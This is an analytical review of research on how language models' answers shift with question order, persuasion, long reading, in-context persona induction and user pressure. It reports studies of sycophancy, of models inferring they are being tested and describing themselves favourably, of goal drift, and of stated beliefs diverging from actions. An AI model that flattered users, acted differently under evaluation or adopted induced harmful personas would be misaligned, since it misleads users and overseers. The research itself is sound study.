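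Several similar questions in a row can also reveal the purpose of a test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues varied how many personality questions a model saw and found that models could infer they were being evaluated. If a model then describes itself more favorably, the earlier questions have probably changed its report. Reordering the questions would not reveal this effect, because the model would recognize a personality test in any order.

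*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison with people. It uses a survey in which 843 Americans rated their support for affordable housing an eighth of a mile from home and two miles from home, in random order. Support was lower for the nearer project, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters on a four-point scale. Eight open models answered the same questions in the roles of owners and renters from different parties. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to the human result, with a drop 0.242 points larger for homeowners than for renters.

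That figure is an average across the two question orders. The difference changed by 0.367 points with question order, which works out to about 0.06 when the nearby project came first and 0.43 when the distant one did. Neither value is close to the human figure. Three other models also showed a reliable shift. Among the people, the shift was only 0.036 and not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the sample was too small to rule out a shift of about 0.2. Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether the models were more sensitive to order than the people were.

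*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that order affected GPT-4o's answers but not people's in one of its two conditions. The researchers could not test Claude for this effect in that condition because its answers did not vary.

The most systematic evidence comes from Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, who tested 22 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two different yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own first answer and measured

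κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No")

where ℓ is the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" on the second question. A positive κ corresponds to carryover and a negative one to backfire.

The models' answers moved in both directions, as people's do. The share of pairs with a positive κ ranged from 12% in one model to 100% in another. In all three families where Armstrong could compare a base model with a tuned version, the share was lower after tuning. It fell from 93% to 48% in Mistral-7B, from 74% to 52% in Qwen3-4B, and from 63% to 44% in Qwen2.5-7B. A negative κ can be sensible, since someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the meaning of the questions cannot explain the drop, because the questions were the same before and after tuning. The method also forces some models to continue from an answer they would never have given.

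Armstrong also looked for the source of the effect in the models' activations, subtracting the activation at an inserted "No" from the one at an inserted "Yes" and averaging the differences over many questions. This gives a direction that different topics share. Removing it across a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect in any model, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75% in the tuned models. The effect therefore looks more like a general trace of having said yes or no, whose influence depends on the next question, than like belief sampling, in which an earlier question makes particular considerations easier to recall. In a few models, removing the direction also changed answers to questions asked alone, so it probably carries some of their general tendency to say yes or no.

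### The QQ equality

Human order effects follow a regular pattern, and checking whether a language model shows the same pattern is a stricter test than checking whether its answers change with question order. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half of the sample was asked about Clinton first, and the other half about Gore first.

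| Honest and trustworthy | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The gap between the two men was 18 points when each was asked about first and 3 points when each was asked about second. Yet the chance that a respondent answered differently about the two barely changed, from 0.221 in one order to 0.225 in the other.

The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", states that this chance is the same in both orders. For questions A and B, let P₁ be the probabilities when A comes first and P₂ the probabilities when B comes first. Then

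q = [P₁(A yes, B no) + P₁(A no, B yes)] − [P₂(A yes, B no) + P₂(A no, B yes)]

and the equality holds when q = 0. The two bracketed terms describe different groups of people, so nothing in probability theory forces them to match. They can match even when order has a large effect. Both ratings were 7 or 8 points higher when Gore came first, because more people called both men honest and fewer called neither honest. The share who distinguished between them stayed the same.

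Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived the equality from a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum physics, in which one measurement changes the state that the next is made on. The model does not require quantum processes in the brain. Wang and colleagues then found that the equality held closely in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

Nor does the equality prove that the quantum model is correct. Kang shows that a much simpler process also satisfies it. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come alone. If u and v are the chances of a yes to each question when it comes first, the chance of disagreement is

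(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + v(1 − u)]

Swapping u and v leaves this unchanged, so q = 0. With r = 0.4, the process reproduces the Gallup ratings fairly well, predicting 61% for Gore after Clinton and 57% for Clinton after Gore. But it predicts a 0.30 chance of disagreement, well above the real figure, because it treats opinions of the two men as unrelated apart from the repetition. It also predicts that order effects should grow with the gap between u and v, and in the human data they did not (the correlation was 0.04).

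### Kang's audit of one model

In July 2026, Kang tested whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, satisfies the equality. Of the 18 pairs of questions in the test, ten came from old surveys, three were copies of those with new names (Tony Blair and Gordon Brown in place of Clinton and Gore), and five were new.

1. Ask question A and record the model's probabilities for the two answer labels.
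2. Make two copies of the conversation and insert a different answer to A in each, as if the model had given it.
3. Ask question B in both copies and record the probabilities again.
4. Multiply each of these by the probability of the inserted first answer, which gives a probability for every combination of answers.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with B first.

Most questions used the neutral labels A and B, with a key above each question defining them. Kang ran each of these questions twice, swapping the meanings of the letters the second time, and averaged the results.

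The model violated the equality by more than 0.02 on 13 of the 18 pairs. But 17 of the pairs were saturated, meaning that the model put nearly all its probability on one answer. Kang counted a pair as saturated if this probability exceeded 0.99 at more than half of the points measured. For such pairs, q mostly reflects whether a near-certain answer flipped between the two orders, so the violations don't establish that the model differs from people in satisfying the equality.

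The result could also depend on which letter meant yes. For the Clinton and Gore questions, q was −0.56 when A meant yes and +0.92 when it meant no. The average, 0.18, is far from both values, and the human figure was about 0.004 in magnitude. On four other question pairs, including Blair and Brown, the model satisfied the equality under only one of the two letter assignments.

The equality could hold even when question order changed the model's answers. For one pair of questions, the model answered yes to both with a probability of 39% and no to both with a probability of 61%. In the reverse order, it answered no to both every time. Its two answers never disagreed in either order, so q was still 0.

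Kang then told the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the original survey, which was possible for eight of the pairs. Seven of the eight were saturated under this instruction. The values of q still changed, and for one pair from 1979, q went from −0.01 to −1.00, the lowest possible value. A value of −1.00 means that the two answers never disagreed in one order and always disagreed in the other.

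Faulty readings are unlikely to explain these results. The two labels together had almost all of the probability at every point, and when Kang sampled answers for a few pairs, they matched the recorded probabilities. However, the measurements contained little information about the kind of process that produced the answers.

### One model and a population

Saturation alone does not make a model unlike a person, because the figure of 0.221 came from counting people, each of whom could have been completely certain. Repeated runs of one model are no substitute for a sample of respondents, so a closer imitation of a survey would combine different models or personas in the same proportions for both question orders. Kang proves that if every member of such a mixture satisfies the QQ equality, the mixture does too. A mixture can also satisfy the equality when some of its members don't, because violations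 in opposite directions can cancel out.

Personas have not made models' answers vary enough so far. Cai and colleagues gave their models personas with different political parties and housing situations, but in the typical group, Qwen 2.5 14B's answers had only about a tenth of the variance of people's answers. For three of the eight models, answers did not vary at all in at least half of the groups.

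Matching people's percentages on each question would not be enough to satisfy the QQ equality, which concerns how two answers go together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making a model answer like a particular group, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Training the model on text written by members of the group came closer to the group's percentages. Describing the group in the prompt was slightly better at reproducing which opinions go together, but neither method came close to the human pattern. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) tries to solve this by training one model on complete questionnaires from real people, with the questions in random order.

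The probability a model assigns to a label may not match what the model would write. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that a model's most probable first token often differs from its answer when it can reply freely.

Saturation can also hide an effect of question order. If an earlier answer lowers the log-odds of "Yes" from 8 to 6, the probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.75%, which almost nobody would notice by reading the replies. Armstrong's κ detects such a shift because it uses log-odds, but for the same reason its size is a poor guide to how often an answer would change.

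Kang's results show that a test can pass its technical checks and still yield very little information, but they come from one model with four billion parameters, so they don't show how often this happens in other models. Armstrong's data suggest that saturation is common. Across 19 tuned models, about two thirds of the second questions, when asked alone, had an answer with a probability of at least 0.99. Most of the models in these studies are small or have since been replaced, and many of the methods require probabilities or activations that companies do not always release.

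The direction of an order effect is harder to generalise from one model. Armstrong also tested the model that Kang used. The second answer moved towards the first in 12% of pairs when the system prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. The attention components that contributed most to the effect under the survey prompt worked in the opposite direction under the assistant prompt. In the other five models that Armstrong tested this way, such components worked in the same direction under both prompts.

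## How far do stated beliefs move after conversation, reading or examples?

Geng and colleagues measure how a model's opinions change after long contexts, such as an extended argument with a user or a whole book to summarise. They ask the model a question, give it a task that fills its context, and then ask the same question again with the task still in view. They count the stated belief as shifted if the model switches from one of two opposing statements to the other. The model also rates its agreement from 0 to 100. To test behaviour, they have a second model judge which statement the first model's chosen action fits.

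### Argument and reading

Two of the tasks are deliberate attempts to change the model's mind. In a debate, two models from different companies start on opposite sides and try to convince each other. In persuasion, one model spends ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a single technique: facts, values, social norms, empathy or the endorsement of respected people. The topics are 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused as unsafe. In one dilemma, artists want to stage a loud performance in a public square before the city has processed their sound permit.

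The other two tasks involved no persuader. In the reading task, a model summarised up to 80,000 words from one of 14 political works. Seven were conservative-leaning works such as Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and seven were progressive-leaning works such as Marx's *Capital*. In the research task, an agent looked up the same works on the web and wrote a report. The questions asked before and after came from a list of 51 survey topics, including gun control and rent control.

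The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
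| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 moved most under argument. Its stated belief changed on 61 to 73% of items, depending on the technique, and its ratings moved 27 to 36 points towards the other side. But GPT-5 and Claude apparently argued with each other, so the highest rate, 72.7%, reflects Claude's persuasiveness as well as GPT-5's readiness to be persuaded. Claude often refused the unsafe requests, and Geng and colleagues think this helped it convince GPT-5 that the requests were harmful. A developer might therefore welcome some of these changes.

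The effect of reading depended heavily on the book. Grok 4 changed 13.7% of its answers after reading Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* and 51.0% after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*. Conservative works generally had more effect, probably because the models mostly gave progressive answers to begin with, so more of their answers could shift in a conservative direction. Research had less effect than reading. Geng and colleagues note that research agents tend to keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts, partly for copyright reasons.

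### Answers and actions

During persuasion, stated beliefs moved in the early rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Reading two conservative works shifted stated beliefs more as the text lengthened from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with two progressive works, an answer usually changed early or not at all.

In *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of the work for AIhub, Geng concludes that an agent can deny that its position has changed while making different choices. The table seems to support this, since after research GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs but 9.9% of its actions. However, the actions may be less repeatable than the stated beliefs. Gemini changed between 18% and 33% of its actions after each of the 14 works, in both reading and research and whatever the author's politics, which is roughly what one would expect if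 many of its actions varied from run to run.

Some of the scenarios are also ambiguous. In one, the model is at a border checkpoint and must approve or deny an applicant with missing documents. The judge counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official with no opinion on immigration would probably deny entry too. The change in actions grew over ten rounds of persuasion, which is better evidence because random variation shouldn't increase with the length of an argument.

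The figures for Grok 4 are also inconsistent. The results for individual books imply that it changed 32.5% of its actions after reading, but the main table gives 23.3%. It is therefore unclear whether reading changed Grok's actions more or less than its answers.

### What would have changed anyway?

Geng and colleagues did not measure how often a model changes its answer when someone just repeats the question or puts neutral filler before it, and their significance tests do not make up for this. To assess the effect of reading, they tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero. A share can't be negative, so a model that occasionally answers at random could pass this test without being influenced by what it read. The AIhub article nevertheless presents p-values below 0.05 as evidence that the shifts are not noise.

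The detailed results roughly substitute for the missing baseline. Grok 4 changed only one of its 51 answers after researching *The Second Sex*, and GPT-5 changed none after researching five of the works. So asking these survey questions again probably changes few answers by itself, and it can't explain why Grok changed half of its answers after researching some books.

An effect of length is harder to rule out. After the seven progressive works, Grok changed between 14% and 28% of its choices, but its average rating moved by no more than 1.2 points on the 100-point scale. Perhaps any very long text changes answers to close questions, in both directions. Repeating the test with neutral filler would check this. After three of the conservative works, by contrast, Grok's ratings moved by about 55 points, which is strong evidence that the content mattered. The headline figure of 27.2% averages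 these two different results.

The debate figures are also limited because the researchers chose questions on which the models disagreed. The instructions for generating the dilemmas asked for cases with no obviously correct answer. Models would presumably change their answers less often on settled questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, so 54.7% is not an estimate of what share of GPT-5's beliefs would change in a debate.

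Choosing only dilemmas on which two models disagree can also create apparent shifts. Suppose one model always says yes to a dilemma and another says yes 80% of the time. The dilemma enters the experiment only if the second model happens to say no. When the researchers ask that model again, it will say yes 80% of the time, even if nobody has argued with it. This is regression to the mean, and it would inflate the measured shift if the answers used to select the dilemmas also served as the starting point. Collecting new initial answers after the selection would remove this inflation.

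Later experiments have added some of these controls and used newer models. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for yes/no verdicts on computer code, forum comments and meals. Each item appeared both in a fresh context and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. Temkit ran every condition ten times. In fresh contexts, a model gave its most common answer about 97% of the time. After earlier verdicts, its most common answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Answers moved about twice as much on items where a model had already wavered as on items where it had been consistent, which supports the worry about choosing contested items. Fifty earlier verdicts had about the same effect as five.

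An evenly split history moved the verdicts almost as much as a mostly negative one. A researcher who compared only the negative history with a fresh context would therefore have thought its negativity caused an effect that a balanced history also produces. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Temkit describes an overall shift towards "no", but the formula for the scores and the probabilities recorded in two of the models both imply that "no" became less likely.

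*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared real coding sessions with truly neutral filler, which was meaningless text with the same length and turn structure. The researchers copied the sessions at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language was its favourite. They then asked the same question after the filler. A model might say it had no preferences after the filler but choose Python after the real session. In a test of 23 models on one long session, 17 moved by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely an answer kept to an assistant's usual manner.

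The change was present at the first checkpoint and did not grow over the session. Shuffled text from the same session and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. Answers to factual questions hardly changed, so the work seems to have affected how the models talked about themselves more than what they treated as true. The size of the change is uncertain because model judges from five families gave conflicting results on whether the average over all 57 sessions was positive. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 moved by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly moved, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

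### A model's own earlier turns

After a debate, the context contains the model's own statements as well as its opponent's. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, introduce a framework called History Echoes to measure whether a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. They studied hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal and sycophancy. For each, they calculated

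T = P(present now | present last turn) + P(absent now | absent last turn)

If the last turn makes no difference, the two probabilities add up to 1. A sum above 1 means the behaviour tends to persist, and a sum of 2 would mean it never changes.

The researchers put similar questions together to imitate a coherent conversation, then repeated the experiment with the questions shuffled. The first two columns are averages over three open models. The last column is from a further test in which the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same question after different previous turns.

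| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions together | Questions shuffled | Same question, different last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a correct answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
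| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic, but similarity between the questions is a simpler explanation for part of the result. If five requests in a row are about making weapons, a model will probably refuse all five even if it can't see the earlier ones. Similar questions tend to get similar responses, so T can exceed 1 even when the last turn has no influence. Shuffling removes this similarity along with the coherence.

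The test that holds the question fixed is therefore fairer, and its values are mostly much smaller. Some carryover remains, especially for sycophancy and one of the refusal sets. The comparison is imperfect because the fixed-question test used one model and a smaller pool of questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had values between 0.99 and 1.40 for hallucination and sycophancy, but only with similar questions grouped together, so the same doubt applies to these results.

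Simhi and colleagues also averaged the models' activations over turns with a behaviour and over turns without it, then measured the angle between the two averages. Behaviours with a wider angle persisted more, with a correlation of 0.78 across models and question sets. The researchers describe the model as geometrically trapped by its past. But when they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared while the angles stayed about the same. A wide angle may make it easier to distinguish refusing from complying, but it doesn't by itself keep a model refusing.

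Other experiments insert the earlier turn directly, which avoids the problem of similar questions. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), a false statement in the context cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one dataset from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell when the inserted text was true, and even when it was the answer the model had given on its own.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a similar test of behaviour, in which an agent must switch from one goal to another partway through a long simulation. Most of the newer models kept to their goals when they had produced all the earlier steps themselves, but most drifted when the researchers gave them a ready-made record of earlier steps. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning showed no drift. An agent that seems stable in its own sessions may therefore be less stable when it continues someone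 else's.

### Masking the relevant sentences

To find out which parts of a book changed a model's answers, Geng and colleagues scored every sentence for its similarity to a survey topic. They then masked the 10, 50, 100 or 200 closest sentences and repeated the experiment with six works and ten topics. With the conservative works, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers whether it read the full text or the version with 200 sentences masked. With the progressive works, masking 200 sentences lowered the figure from 70.0% to 53.4%. DeepSeek's results rose and fell without a clear pattern.

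Grok's answers evidently did not depend on a few passages about the topic. Geng and colleagues infer that the broader framing of the text caused the shift. But 80,000 words contain thousands of sentences, so masking 200 of them leaves most of an author's argument in place. A reader can infer a free-market defender's view of rent control without reading a sentence about rents. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the similarity scores are a crude guide to relevance.

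They also tried the reverse, giving Grok only the closest sentences. Ten sentences from the conservative works changed 76.7% of its answers, and ten from the progressive works changed 63.3%. So the relevant passages could produce much of the effect alone, even though the effect didn't require them. Answers on these ten topics also changed far more than answers on the full list of 51, and without a baseline it is hard to say how easily they would have changed after any text.

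Masking can't remove what a text suggests about its speaker. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* isolates this effect by pairing nonsensical questions, unrelated to safety, with yes/no answers and changing only the answers. Even so, models' responses to later questions about safety depended on the persona those answers implied.

### Evoking a persona without naming it

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used biographical facts instead. They gave models question-and-answer pairs about Adolf Hitler, such as "Where were you born?" with the answer "I was born in Austria near the German border." Each pair was true and harmless, and none was meant to identify him on its own. They then asked five questions about identity, including the model's name and its mother's name, and a set of unrelated questions.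 They asked each question in a separate conversation and repeated it 20 times.

With a few facts, Llama 3.3 70B still answered as an assistant. The share of its answers that matched Hitler's rose steeply at around six facts and reached nearly 100% by 15. GPT-4.1's share levelled off at about 90%. At the same time, both models gave fewer acceptable answers to unrelated questions. With 32 facts, Llama's score on these fell to between 20 and 30 out of 100, while GPT-4.1's fell only to between 70 and 80. On a wider set of 38 questions, Llama's average fell less, from about 91 to 74.

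The steep rise doesn't require a special threshold. Berczi and colleagues draw on a model of belief dynamics by Bigelow and colleagues, in which each example adds evidence on a scale of log-odds. In its simplest form,

log-odds of the persona after k facts = b + w · k

where b is the model's starting inclination and w is the weight of one fact. With b = −6 and w = 1, the probability of the persona is 5% after three facts, 50% after six and 95% after nine. The curve is almost flat before and after this range. Temkit's histories started at five turns, so they could have missed a similar rise.

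The effect depends on both the model and the persona. The Hitler facts had less effect on GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 than on Llama, but a single example made GPT-4.1 answer as the murderous Terminator of the 1984 film 44% of the time. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no persona, even with 90 examples, although training on the same lists had produced personas in earlier work. Berczi and colleagues think that examples in a context produce a persona only if they point to a character that the model has already learned well from its training data.

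A person and a list of birds differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the biographical content. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses closer controls, including neutral question-and-answer pairs of the same length and facts from other people's biographies. Matching facts had a larger effect than these controls.

A commenter on the post tried to reproduce some of the results with Llama 3.3 70B by putting 15 pairs into a single message. The model often wrote that someone seemed to be assembling a profile, and then answered neutrally or described what such a person might think. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that inducing a persona through examples is "largely role-play". *Personascope* gives another reason not to rely on the name a model uses for itself. GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort whichever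 method the researchers used to induce the persona, but its answers to questions about behaviour differed substantially between methods.

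## When is a changed answer a reasonable update?

Some of the changes that followed arguments and books may have been reasonable. If Claude gave GPT-5 good reasons to think a request was harmful, GPT-5 should have changed its answer. The usual standard is that an answer should change in proportion to the strength of the evidence, and should not change in response to irrelevant text. Shapira and colleagues add that an update should be judged by the support available when the model answers. A model therefore updates reasonably when it follows a reliable source, even if that leads to an error, but not when it follows a baseless guess that happens to be right.

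### Bayes' rule with one source

Bayes' rule expresses this standard as a calculation. It multiplies the probability of each answer before the evidence (the prior) by the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer were correct (the likelihood), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and a source endorses the second. If the source is right 70% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it will endorse the second option with probability 0.7 if that option is correct and 0.1 if another one is. The new probability of the second option is

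(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.07 / 0.16 ≈ 0.44

| Option | Prior | Source right 70% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Second (endorsed) | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With the 70% source, the model should become much less sure of the first option but still choose it. It should switch only if the source is right more than about 73% of the time. A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing and should have no effect. An experiment that counts only changed answers will miss reasonable updates that change the model's confidence but not its answer.

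The size of the update also depends on how the source's errors are distributed. If the second option is a tempting mistake and all of the source's errors fall on it, the endorsement is weaker evidence, and the option's probability rises only to 0.21 with the 70% source and to 0.50 with the 90% source.

### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested whether frontier models respond to the strength of a source. They gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) multiple-choice exam questions that the models could answer correctly. To each question they added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, found most plausible. They varied the source of the endorsement: the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources in agreement, or a lookup tool that the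 model itself had called.

The models followed the credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They followed the lookup tool especially often, and most models followed a user who merely reported the tool's result nearly as often as the tool itself. In another version, the prompt stated that the source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often when the stated accuracy was higher. The researchers also had the user and a source endorse different wrong options, swapping the options and the order of the statements between prompts. Models that changed their answer usually chose the more trustworthy source's option over the user's.

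This is roughly the order that Bayes' rule would suggest, but the models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another person without credentials. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured this gap in mostly smaller and older models. They gave the models some evidence, added that either a named third person or the user believed an outcome would occur, and asked for the probability of that outcome. Replacing the third person with the user raised the log-odds by less than 0.1 in GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but by 1.16 in the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. Starting from a probability of 50%, those increases would raise it to about 52% and 76%.

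Atwell and colleagues also compared each answer with the one Bayes' rule gives for the model's own prior and likelihoods. The user's opinion increased the error when the model had already moved too far, and generally reduced it when the model had moved too little. The increase follows from the definitions, because raising an estimate that is already too high makes it worse. Their Bayesian answer also leaves out the user's opinion, so any response to that opinion counts as unwarranted, even if the user might know something.

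### Less sycophantic or more stubborn?

A model could avoid sycophancy by ignoring all suggestions, including correct ones. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models first got wrong and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's correct suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time, respectively.

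Half of these suggestions were correct and half were wrong, so the 78% for Sonnet 5 doesn't measure how often it accepts a user's false claims. With the credible source, Sonnet 5 averaged 98%, so it must have accepted at least about 95% of each kind. The 27% for Opus 5 is less informative, because Opus 5 could have accepted half of the correct suggestions and hardly any of the wrong ones, or the reverse.

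Opus 5 deferred less to users, but it also treated users and credible sources much the same. Whether this is stubbornness depends on how sure it was of its answers. In a four-option question, a model that is 99% sure of its answer should keep it even when a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees, while a model that is 60% sure should usually switch to the source's answer.

Shapira and colleagues note that differences in confidence could explain why some models resist both users and experts. So they also compared each model with itself under measures against sycophancy, such as system prompts that warned only about deferring to the user. These measures reduced deference to credible sources as well as to users. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in two small open ones. A sycophancy score is therefore hard to interpret without a matching test of whether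 the model still accepts good corrections.

### Does it matter who reads the answer?

The user is also normally the audience, but in the private-grader test described earlier, the user's false claim had a similar effect whether or not the user would see the answer. To check that the models could use the instruction about the audience, Shapira and colleagues added a second decision to some prompts. A choice called RELAY earned points only if the user received the response, while SAFE earned a fixed number regardless. The better choice depended on the audience in two of the four versions and was always SAFE in the other two, which would reveal a model that chose RELAY whenever the user was reading. The models used the information about the audience when it affected which choice was better.

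The private-grader test changes little besides the audience, whereas a private survey questionnaire removes the interviewer and also slows the pace. The survey is the better test in other respects. A respondent alone with a form can see that the interviewer has gone, while a model has only the prompt to go on and may suspect an experiment. Shapira also told the model, in both versions of the prompt, that the user's approval would not affect the score, so even the answers the user would see were given without an incentive that is present in many real conversations.

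The null result is therefore evidence against the model calculatedly changing the answer it reports, but it can't rule out a habitual change. A model could repeat the user's option to any audience while still representing its original answer as true. Layer-by-layer studies of sycophancy look for that original answer inside the model.

The user's request may matter more than who reads the reply. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how closely a model's expressed support for a claim follows the user's attitude when the user offers no new evidence. They had other models estimate the probability implied by each prompt and each response, converted both to log-odds, and calculated the slope of response against prompt for each of 349 claims. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's.

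In conversation, the flagship models of August 2026 scored from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, the scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Fable 5 at 19. Botas and colleagues included only tasks in which it clearly mattered whether the claim was true. It seems unlikely that receiving a task made the models believe the claims more, so the rise looks like a change in what they reported, or at least a failure to voice doubts. Fable 5's score of about 0 is imprecise because the scores depended on which of two models had written the prompts. In conversation, every tested model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

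### Removing a thousand weights

Deference to users and learning from experts could be correlated without sharing a mechanism. To test whether they share one, Shapira and colleagues disabled weights that support sycophancy in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and checked whether the models still learned from experts.

They first collected 512 examples in which a model had abandoned a correct answer because the user suggested another or expressed doubt. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ, the negative log-probability of the sycophantic reply:

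change in ℓ ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive value means that the reply would become less likely without the weight. The researchers made a similar estimate on neutral questions and ordinary instructions, and left the weights that mattered most there unchanged. They then took the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest sycophancy scores, out of billions, and set them to zero. None of the examples involved an expert, a textbook or a tool.

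After pruning, Llama changed its answer 37.5% of the time on new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4% of the time, down from 51.3%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same parts of the model had almost no effect. The pruned models' scores on tests of reading, knowledge and coding fell by less than four points. They could also still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the context, so they had not simply lost the ability to use context.

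But they also responded less to reliable sources. The table gives the average shift in log-odds in the direction the source suggested.

| Statement from a reliable source | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts the right answer to a model that was wrong | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Asserts a wrong answer to a model that was right | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
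| Doubts the model's wrong answer | 1.84 → 1.57 | 17.20 → 11.29 |
| Doubts the model's right answer | 4.24 → 3.68 | 22.61 → 13.43 |

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so sycophancy and updating on reliable sources share a substantial portion of their weights, but not all.

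It is less clear whether the shared part weighs evidence or just favours whichever option the context names. In Llama, pruning cut the effect of asserted answers by 40 to 53% but the effect of doubts, which name no alternative, by only about 14%. This fits the second explanation. The Qwen result does not, because doubts lost at least as much of their effect as assertions. Before pruning, a user's unsupported false claim moved Llama by 5.59, compared with 6.49 for a reliable source, so the shared machinery in this model evidently responded little to reliability. Pruning had no consistent effect on flattery about users' work or on agreement with their moral views, so these may depend on something else.

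### Worked examples as evidence

Context can also provide evidence about what kind of answer the user wants. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each in-context example as evidence for a hidden concept, such as a persona. They showed models up to 128 answers to questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", all of which fitted a psychopath, a narcissist or some other persona. The matching answer was yes for half of the questions and no for the other half, so a model could not succeed by repeating one word. The researchers also steered the models by adding a direction for the persona to their activations. The formula for the result is

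log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

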